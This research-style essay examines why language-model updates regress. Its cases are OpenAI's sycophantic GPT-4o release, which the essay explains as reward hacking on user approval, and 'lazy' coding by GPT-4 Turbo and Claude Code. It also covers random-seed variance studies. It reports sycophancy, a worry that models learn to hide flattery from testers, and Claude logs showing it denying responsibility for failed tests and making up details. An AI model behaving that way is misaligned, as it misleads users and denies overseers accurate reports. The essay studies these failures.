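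The two accounts differ on the remaining check, the staff's "vibe check". OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. It also says that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. According to the Times investigation, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

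These accounts may be compatible if the Slack discussion didn't count as hands-on testing. But that is a rather narrow reading of OpenAI's statement, and under it the statement would still leave readers with the wrong impression. If the Times is right, the people responsible for judging the model's personality had named the fault before release.

OpenAI then had to decide whether some experts' bad feeling about the update was enough reason to hold it back despite good test results. It released the update, citing the positive response from users, and has since called this the wrong decision. It also said the experts had been picking up on something its other tests missed.

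The outline of the Times story matches OpenAI's own account of the release date, the good A/B results and the uneasy testers. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, spoke on the record about how the company came to measure usage and about the hurried meeting that followed the release. The details about the Slack channel and the figures on daily returns come from unnamed employees, several of whom agreed in each case. The Times also reports that the version OpenAI restored, called GG internally, was sycophantic too, and the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima reports the same. Altman had publicly complained about the "last couple of" updates, which would include GG.

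OpenAI had earlier warnings too. In March, Altman and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails alerted the company to this new behaviour. According to the Journal report that Low reproduces, some staff had also warned that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe.

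### How the episode fits the two readings

The strong form of the mechanism-change reading requires that a gain in capability displaced a good disposition. There was probably some gain, since OpenAI claimed one in its release notes and its engineers had selected the candidates partly for intelligence. But OpenAI published no benchmark results for the update, as Neowin noted at the time, so nobody outside the company can say how large the gain was.

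Connecting the gain to the flattery is even harder. The Journal's sources said that pre-release versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between answers from two models. These were earlier versions, so the evidence is indirect. Still, it suggests that training on user approval could make a model much more popular without making it much more capable. In that case, the flattery and the better problem-solving in April may have come from different changes in the same update.

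Two successive updates improved the model's technical skills and also left it sycophantic, which someone who favours the mechanism-change reading might cite as support. In March, OpenAI had released GG with improvements in mathematics, science and coding, and according to the Times it restored GG in April because it didn't want to lose them. But OpenAI bundles many changes into each update. If it regularly adds technical training and user-preference training at the same time, we should expect skill and flattery to rise together whether or not one causes the other.

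Training probably rewarded the sycophancy. OpenAI blamed a weakened primary reward signal and an added signal based on user approval, and the Times reports that teams examining what went into HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But OpenAI published nothing comparable to its later audit of the goblin habit. A comparison of the reward scores for flattering and frank answers would have been much more convincing than its statement that user feedback "can sometimes" favour agreeable ones.

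The clearest evidence against the strong form is how easily people noticed the change. Expert testers sensed something wrong by talking to the model before release, and ordinary users saw it within days. Neither group needed unusual inputs or access to the model's internals. No deployment test measured sycophancy, so we'd expect the offline evaluations to look good, as they did, however bad the sycophancy was. The testers' conversations were also one of OpenAI's checks, so its existing checks did not all miss the problem.

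The range of bad behaviour is harder to interpret. Users presumably rewarded compliments, and the model may have generalized from those to validating delusions and encouraging anger. Users may also have rewarded these behaviours directly, since an angry person may well be pleased to hear that their anger is justified. To find out, we would need to see which conversations earned high ratings in training, and OpenAI hasn't released them.

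Like any rollback, this one can't isolate the reward's effect, and the version it restored was already sycophantic.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came closer than most commentators to the mechanism-change reading. The day before OpenAI completed the rollback, he told Goldman that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". In a sense he was right, because the model was doing what OpenAI's own rules prohibited. But training that rewards approval would give a model goals its developer didn't want, so Adler's description fits the misspecification reading as well.

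Adler's second worry does go further. He thought that training a model not to flatter people may teach it only to avoid flattery they will recognise. A developer testing the model might then find nothing wrong. This would be much closer to the strong form, but HH isn't an example, because its flattery was very easy to recognise. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Goldman that fully solving the problem would probably require substantial changes to how developers train models. That claim is about how hard sycophancy is to remove, and it is consistent with both readings.

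### How much weight OpenAI's account can bear

Nearly everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI. Georgetown Law's review, whose authors include former chief technologists of two American consumer-protection agencies, noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged independent verification. The reviewers wanted to know which metrics OpenAI used, how the update scored on them, what score it needed for release, and who approved it. The review also describes the episode as reward hacking, meaning the model exploited the feedback to win approval. But that explanation relies on OpenAI's statements about its reward signals, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

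We also can't learn much from OpenAI's posts about changes inside the model, even if the posts are accurate. OpenAI describes its rewards, tests and decision, but reports no comparison of the model's internal processing before and after the update. We can adequately explain what happened without a hidden change of mechanism, but one may still have occurred.

OpenAI also had reasons to prefer an explanation that pointed to a fixable fault. It reported 500 million weekly users at the time, and a company can rebalance a reward without giving up its training method or alarming its customers. In line with that diagnosis, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, take testers' impressions more seriously and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, but it didn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

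User signals were also valuable to OpenAI. One person who worked on the model told the Journal that the signals had produced a "wow" bump in engagement. In December 2025, with Google's Gemini gaining on ChatGPT, Altman told employees to improve the product through "better use of user signals". OpenAI said it had by then adjusted its training so that such signals would not become too powerful. It may be right, but it had a commercial reason to believe that the problem was how much weight the signals carried and that it could keep using them safely.

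On the other hand, OpenAI's explanation is embarrassing. The company admitted that it had no deployment test for a behaviour its own rules prohibited, and that it had overruled its experts. A company that cared only about its reputation might have preferred to blame a change that nobody could have foreseen. The Times contradicts OpenAI on whether anyone had raised sycophancy before release, and OpenAI's version makes the company look better. But if the Times is right, the fault was even easier to see than OpenAI admitted, which strengthens the misspecification reading.

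## Case reports: complaints of laziness in GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Code

OpenAI named a likely cause for GPT-4o's flattery, but it has never named one for an earlier complaint, that GPT-4 Turbo had become lazy. Users call a model lazy when it leaves out work it is able to do. Typically, a user asked for a complete program and the model wrote the outline of a function, with a comment such as "implement method here" in place of the code. Users made much the same complaint about Anthropic's Claude Code in 2026, and Anthropic traced it to changes that did not alter the model's weights.

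### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Over the following weeks, more and more users reported bad or incomplete answers, especially to requests for code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. OpenAI replied on X on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness was unintentional and that model behaviour can be unpredictable. It added that an update may worsen answers to only some prompts, and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice (posts reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable, 2023).

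If that is right, the weights stayed the same while the complaints grew. That would rule out a new model in December, but the November model may have been lazy from the start. OpenAI commented only on the model, so it may still have changed ChatGPT's system prompt. It also said that separate training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models, so some regressions could be due to chance.

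Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December, an idea usually called "winter break." The idea is somewhat plausible, because a system prompt can contain the date, and a model with fixed weights could then behave differently from month to month. Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a May date in the system prompt and 477 times with a December date. Willison published his result. The answers averaged 4,298 characters with the May date and 4,086 with the December date, and according to a t-test, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in four million.

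Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that a t-test was invalid because the lengths did not follow a bell curve. He ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* With 477 answers in each group, a t-test is usually reliable even when the data are skewed, so his failure to find the effect is more persuasive than his objection. CIO Dive also reported that some users had trouble reproducing the effect. Lynch measured the length of answers, which can be 5% shorter without leaving anything out. He didn't test whether the date made the model skip parts of the task.

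In January 2024 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo. *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) said it would complete tasks such as writing code more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The announcement gave no cause for the laziness and no measurements of it. The Decoder had mentioned one hypothesis, that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4 Turbo (trained a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one) and some skills were lost in the process. Nobody outside the company could check this.

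### A test for lazy code

The best measurements come from Aider, a program that lets a language model edit a user's code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark of 89 Python tasks that its developer designed to provoke laziness. He searched large files from nine popular open-source projects for long methods (functions that belong to a class) that could stand alone. In each task, the model must move one such method out of its class without otherwise changing it. This takes little ingenuity, but the model has to write out a lot of code.

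A script then checks the edited file. The file must be valid Python, and the function must exist outside the class. The script also compares the number of nodes in the function's syntax tree, which are roughly its grammatical parts, with the number in the original. A function whose body has been replaced by a comment has far too few nodes and fails. The class must still exist and must have shrunk by about the right amount. The developer admits that these checks don't prove the edit is correct, but they catch missing code.

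Aider's older benchmark of 133 short programming exercises would hardly have revealed the problem, because GPT-4 Turbo was usually lazy on only the two or three with the most code. A company that tested its models mainly on short exercises could easily have released this one without noticing the laziness.

On the new benchmark, the November model passed 20% of tasks when it had to write its edits as blocks of text to find and replace. It passed 61% when it wrote them as unified diffs, a standard format that marks added lines with a plus and deleted lines with a minus. With diffs, it left lazy comments on 4 tasks, down from 12.

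The weights and the tasks were the same in both runs, so the November model could do much of the work it had failed to do with the old format. Its low score didn't show that it had lost the ability. The developer suspects that a model writing a diff writes for a program, which can't fill in gaps, rather than for a person, who can follow an informal instruction to add the rest. That is plausible, but he didn't test it separately from the other advantages of diffs.

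But "lazy" is too simple a description of the failures. About 36 more tasks passed after the change of format, while lazy comments disappeared from only 8. Some of the other failures may have been omissions that left no comment. Others were probably clumsy edits that broke the file, which the benchmark also counts as failures. So the threefold drop in lazy comments and the threefold rise in the score partly measure different things.

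The format effect wasn't new, either. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 26% to 59% with the same change, even though 28% of the files were too long for it to read. Whatever made these models sensitive to format was there before GPT-4 Turbo, so the sensitivity can't be evidence that the November update changed how the model worked. (Nor could users simply talk the model out of its laziness. Telling it that they had no hands, or would tip it $2,000, lowered the score in both formats.)

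Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found that the January model did worse than the November model with unified diffs but better with the older format. The title reflects only the first comparison, while the second supports OpenAI's claim that the new version was more thorough. Aider's best results came from diffs, so its users had reason to prefer the November model, but the results don't show that the January version was lazier in general.

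Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reports that OpenAI's April 2024 version passed 34% of the refactoring tasks, and calls it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo by a significant margin. The November model passed 61%, or about 24 more of the 89 tasks, a difference too large to put down to chance. On the older set of short exercises, the April version scored 62%, against 63–66% for the other GPT-4 models, a gap that Aider thought was probably noise. A developer who looked only at the short exercises would have seen almost no regression.

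Aider called dated versions of the model through OpenAI's API and supplied its own instructions, so changes to ChatGPT's system prompt cannot explain the drop. The new weights are the most likely explanation. But we don't know what OpenAI rewarded in training, and a reward that favoured short answers would explain these scores as well as a less ordinary cause would. A single developer caught the laziness with 89 tasks and a script, so it wasn't hidden from testing in the way the strong form of the mechanism-change reading requires.

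### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

Users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. This infrastructure is part of the product layer because it is outside the models' weights.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

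The other two bugs, introduced on 25 and 26 August, affected how the system chose each token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step. One was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to absurd tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. In the other, the compiler for Google's TPU chips could drop the most probable token from consideration, a fault that Anthropic exposed when it rewrote some code and removed an old workaround. The effects depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

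Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. User reports were hard to interpret too. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. But the routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had one bad conversation after another while their colleagues saw nothing wrong. Those users could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had replaced the model with a worse one.

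Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems customers use, but six months later it missed another decline.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic gave dates for the three product-layer changes that it blamed for Claude Code's decline, and listed the models that each one affected.

| Change | In force | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
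| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less reasoning before acting |
| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Loss of earlier reasoning |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Shorter text and worse code |

Anthropic lowered the default effort deliberately, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. The company told users about the change in a dialog box, and most of them kept the new default. After more complaints, it reversed the decision. In this case Anthropic had detected the loss of capability in its tests but wrongly expected users to accept it.

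The caching bug was an ordinary programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the session history, so that at each turn the model has a record of why it made earlier edits. It also stores recent input in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires when a user goes away, and Anthropic decided to save money on sessions idle for more than an hour by clearing old reasoning once, when the user returned. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn and kept only the most recent block, so the model had less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits quickly.

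This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in stale sessions. An internal experiment with message queues made it harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later had its own models review the faulty code along with the related code repositories, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not.

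Anthropic added the length limit to restrain Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. The instruction was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limit in place. This is better evidence of a cause than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4o. But the effect was small and the limit was in force for only four days, so it can explain very little of a decline that users had been reporting since early March.

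None of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April. If they had caused all the complaints, there should have been fewer that week, but Anthropic published no figures showing whether there were. Some users were still unhappy after the last fix. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports one user's claim that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and another complaint that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expected.

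Customers had other reasons for distrust. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong, and that many users suspected it of rationing computing power. Anthropic admitted that demand had stretched its infrastructure but says it never degrades its models on purpose. Either way, lowering a default setting to save computing power does not change a model's weights.

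Outside measurements differed widely. The head of TrustedSec, a security firm, said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. Veracode, which tests code for security flaws, found vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks with Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Those three figures are nearly the same, though Nolan cites both Veracode's results and TrustedSec's as signs of trouble. A public tracker that ran a daily benchmark on Claude Code still showed normal performance in early April, according to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the episode.

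### An audit by users

PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, as the author of the most detailed complaint. The complaint drew on 6,852 session logs, which Claude Code saves on the user's computer. benvanik (2026) posted a copy of the analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and explains that Claude wrote it from his own logs.

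The analysis compares a "good" period, from 30 January to 12 February, with a "degraded" one, from 8 to 23 March. Claude read 6.6 files per edit in the good period and 2.0 in the degraded one. The share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. A script that blocked the model from stopping early or denying responsibility for a failed test fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, and never before.

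These large changes in recorded behaviour are better evidence than a general impression, but benvanik's work had changed too. He went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running up to ten or more across ten projects in March, and his requests to the model rose from about 1,500 to about 119,000. The read-to-edit ratio also varies a lot for other reasons. It fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks of the logs, both of which were in the good period. The script's count of zero is weak evidence if he wrote the script only when the trouble began, and he says he added each phrase after a specific incident.

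The timing doesn't match Anthropic's explanation very well. The ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the company lowered the default effort. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only the first few days of the caching bug and none of the period when the length limit was in place. The dates suggest that something else had happened first, although the symptoms in the audit may align closely with Anthropic's three causes, as InfoQ says.

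The audit had blamed a change in March that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display and also kept the raw reasoning out of the saved files. That answers part of the complaint, but the audit had estimated the length of the reasoning from a coded signature attached to each block, and by this measure the median had already fallen by 67% in late February, before any reasoning was hidden. Cherny didn't dispute the fall, and pointed to two possible causes. One was the medium default, and the other was "adaptive thinking", which arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model determine how long to reason on each turn.

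So the decline in the logs began around the time a new model arrived. The audit can't separate the effects of the new weights, the new way of allocating reasoning, and the growing workload. *The Claude Code Nerf* is right that nobody reported a change to Opus 4.6 itself after its release, but anyone who compares early February with March may be comparing different models.

In a later reply, Cherny examined five conversations from another user, who had used high effort throughout. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, such as a version number for a payment service, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He said the team was investigating and suggested turning adaptive thinking off. Laurenzo had already said that maximum effort did not help her team, which would make sense if the model was skipping its reasoning on some turns whatever the effort setting.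 But the user who had supplied the conversations turned adaptive thinking off and still got poor results.

Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking. Adaptive thinking is the only part of the episode where training might be at fault, because the model's learned behaviour helps determine how much it reasons. Even so, Cherny identified the missing reasoning from ordinary conversation records, and nothing in his account suggests that greater capability had displaced a better disposition.

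### Separating the weights from the product

Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's postmortem that the models themselves were not to blame. That is probably right for the three faults the postmortem describes, though the main evidence for it is the company's statement that its API was unaffected.

Users could check such a claim by sending the same tasks to the shipped product and to a dated version of the model through the API, with the settings fixed. If only the product does badly, its software is the likely cause. Poor results from both would not prove that the weights had changed, because the 2025 bugs also affected the API. Amazon and Google run Claude on their own cloud services too, and the two token-selection bugs never reached those, so running the same tasks there could have exposed these bugs. The routing error did reach those services, but only in a tiny share of requests.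 Few people who complain that a model has become lazy have run tests like these.

Without such a comparison, a complaint is very weak evidence about a model's internals. Users called Claude forgetful and careless when a program was deleting its notes, and they would presumably have used the same words if retraining had made it careless. The complaints about GPT-4 Turbo deserve more weight because Aider tested dated versions and found a large difference between two of them, but its benchmark measured only the code the models wrote, not how training had changed the way they produced it.

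## Repeated training runs: how much models differ when nothing was meant to change

In December 2023, during the complaints about laziness, OpenAI said that training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style, refusals, test scores and even political bias. According to The Decoder, the company called training an "artisanal, multi-person effort". OpenAI gave no figures, so we don't know how large these differences are or how many its checks would catch. But if retraining alone often changes a model's behaviour, it may explain some regressions without a bad reward or a displaced disposition.

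To measure how much models differ by chance, researchers train the same model repeatedly and change only the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples.

### A hundred runs of one recipe

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

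On new examples from the same dataset, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. A model that uses this shortcut would answer that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the worst run scored 0% and the best 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

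Two of these models picked at random would typically differ by almost 20 points. Someone who called one the old version and the other the update could report a dramatic regression, even though their scores on the standard test differed by little more than a point.

On five of HANS's thirty types of example, the best and worst runs were more than 50 points apart. On most of the others, the runs scored about the same, and sometimes they all failed. For example, no run scored above 4% when the first sentence was passive ("the student was stopped by the doctor").

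### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why some behaviours vary like this. If $R(f)$ is the average error of a model $f$ on data like its training data, then the training process could return any model in the set

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R(f) \approx \min_{f'} R(f') \,\}.$$

The process is underspecified if this set contains many models. This matters only if the models behave differently in use, because arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which behaviour the developer gets.

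D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failure, in which the data favour the wrong solution, so identically trained models share the same defect. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so any model that fitted those images well would have used them.

Structural failure is close to the misspecification reading of a bad update. An underspecified failure is different, because the good and bad behaviours scored equally well in training. For example, if the scrupulous raters described earlier only saw users who happened to be right, whether the model learned to be honest or to agree with users could depend on chance.

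The same pattern appeared in larger systems. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. For 30 copies of a stronger classifier, pre-trained on a far larger collection of images, the standard deviation was also about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs, but 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast.

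Their language experiment is more relevant to a chatbot's dispositions, because it measured a social bias. The researchers pre-trained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. All the models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to. But the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

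Some run-to-run variation is noise from a limited test set, since two equally good models can make different mistakes and one can score higher by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but an estimated 0.21 points would remain on an unlimited test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between the trained models. Test-set noise is also far too small to explain the 66-point range in McCoy and colleagues' experiment.

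### Equal scores and different mechanisms

The mechanism-change reading requires that two models can pass the same tests while working differently inside, as the BERT models do. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the relatively successful models as using syntax, and the others as treating a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. It also reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that the two groups occupy separate basins in the space of possible weights, with worse models in between. A developer who looked only at MNLI scores could replace a model that used syntax with one that didn't without noticing.

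But the models had the same pre-trained weights and training data and were about equally good at the task, so no gain in capability caused this difference. The experiment therefore does not support the strong form of the mechanism-change reading.

A hidden internal difference between two versions of a chatbot is weak evidence about whether capabilities generalize further than alignment. Better evidence would be a series of updates in which the chatbot's disposition got worse more often, or by more, when capability rose than when the developer only changed the random seed.

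HANS is also an ordinary behavioural test, so anyone who ran it could see the difference between the models without examining their weights.

### Negative flips

An average score can conceal many changes in individual answers. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. A positive flip goes the other way. If $N$ and $P$ are the shares of all cases that flip in each direction, then

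$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} - N + P,$$

where $A$ is accuracy. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, with 5% of cases flipping from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right. The average has moved by two points, but 12% of cases have changed.

The 5% of tasks that got worse all came from the 80% that used to work, so the new model fails at one in sixteen of the tasks the old model could do. If these failures are independent, someone who depends on 20 such tasks has about a 72% chance of losing at least one. That person can truthfully say the model got worse for them, even though it improved overall. According to Scientific American, OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that some tasks may get worse even as most of its metrics improve.

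Negative flips also happen when nothing has improved. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% if the flips were evenly divided. Retraining alone might therefore produce a negative flip rate as high as the 5% in the example above, at least for an image classifier.

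*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, measured negative flips between successive versions of open language models. The researchers fine-tuned each old and new version for the same task using the same procedure. The table gives their results on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. The last column divides the flip rate by the old version's accuracy.

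| Update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips | Share of old successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 72.2% | 71.5% | 10.5% | 15% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | 32.4% | 69.8% | 2.5% | 8% |

Llama's accuracy hardly changed, yet it failed about one in seven of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The Phi models improved much more and lost fewer correct answers. If gains in capability generally made models lose older good behaviour, we might have expected the Phi models to lose more. But this is only slight evidence against the strong form of the claim, because a correct answer on a multiple-choice test is a sign of capability, not disposition. The model families also differ in many other ways.

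Developers can reduce negative flips by training for consistency. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model, with extra weight on cases the old model had got right. This cut negative flips between two versions of one classifier from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the new version's error rate from 30.3% to 30.5%. Echterhoff and colleagues used a related method to cut flips in the Llama update by about 40%. Without such a penalty, ordinary training does not specifically favor keeping the old model's correct answers.

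### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) brought this problem to wide attention. Its later version adds 500 composite numbers to the all-prime test described earlier. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between March and June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Much of GPT-4's fall came from a change in how it answered. The researchers asked it to think step by step. In March its answers averaged 638 characters, but in June they averaged 4, because the new version answered only yes or no, without the reasoning. When the researchers left the request out, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller gap.

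Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that fine-tuning can suppress an ability a model acquired in pre-training, so the model may still have the ability without showing it. Their own test also made them doubt that the March version of GPT-4 could recognise primes at all.

The 84% doesn't remove that doubt, because the March version could do well on easier composites and still be guessing on harder ones. Chen and colleagues drew their composites from all those between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, which makes them easy to reject. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes greater than 30.

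The coding results support Narayanan and Kapoor more clearly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at these problems and worse at following the instruction to write only code.

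GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. It must therefore have gone from a right answer to a wrong one (a negative flip) on between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions.

To measure how much answers varied when the model stayed the same, Chen and colleagues also asked each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion-survey questions twice. The two answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers differed between March and June. The update therefore changed more answers than random sampling can explain. This doesn't show that OpenAI intended the changes or that its rewards caused them, because retraining on the same data might also have produced some of the differences, which only OpenAI could have tested.

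Kaplan uses a similar baseline, which he calls a null test, and it has the same limitation. He compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model to see how much apparent drift is noise. He also found that a combined score can miss real drift. In a preliminary run covering seven dimensions of alignment, the combined score didn't move, although two of the dimensions clearly shifted.

### Tracking models in service

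Outsiders can now detect much smaller changes than Chen and colleagues could. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which show how strongly the model favoured each one. The researchers average these over repeated requests and compare the averages from two dates. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, they pool the two batches, split them at random many times, and count how often the difference is at least as large.

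In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly running part of a standard benchmark. The team monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) for more than four months. They detected nine changes across 14 endpoints at one provider, Fireworks, and 11 across 71 at another, Chutes. Adjusted for how long they watched each endpoint, the rates were 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes.

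These figures count all changes, not only regressions. The method can't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or different hardware, and a change in the probabilities after "x" may not affect anything users care about. Undisclosed changes still weaken any comparison between a model and its published test results. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one customers receive.

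### Seeds in post-training

There is less evidence from models more like today's assistants, because repeated training is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used three seeds to study cognitive biases in language models, notes that comparisons across seeds are rare. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned with five seeds on standard language tasks. On the least stable task, accuracy had a variance of 18.22, or a standard deviation of about 4 points. No seed was consistently best, including the popular choice of 42.

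*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially compared training recipes on the assumption that running one twice would give the same result. But runs that differed only in their seed varied by roughly twice the error bar people usually quote, which reflects the limited number of test questions. Many published comparisons based on one run per recipe may therefore be less certain than they look.

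*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) comes closer to OpenAI's remark because it measures preferences instead of accuracy. It trained three models by five post-training methods, with three seeds each. The models' agreement score had a typical standard deviation between seeds of 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and method. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, generally made the results less sensitive to the seed.

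This range matters when comparing two versions. The standard deviation of the difference between two independent runs is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one run, so it is about 0.017 at the stable end and 0.107 at the unstable end. A shift of 0.05 would be hard to attribute to chance at the stable end but unremarkable at the unstable end.

### Chance or a shared cause

A developer could apply D'Amour and colleagues' distinction to a bad update by repeating its training with several random seeds. If every copy flattered users, the cause would be something the copies shared, such as the rewards or the data. If only some did, the training would not have determined the behaviour, and chance would partly explain why the released model flattered users.

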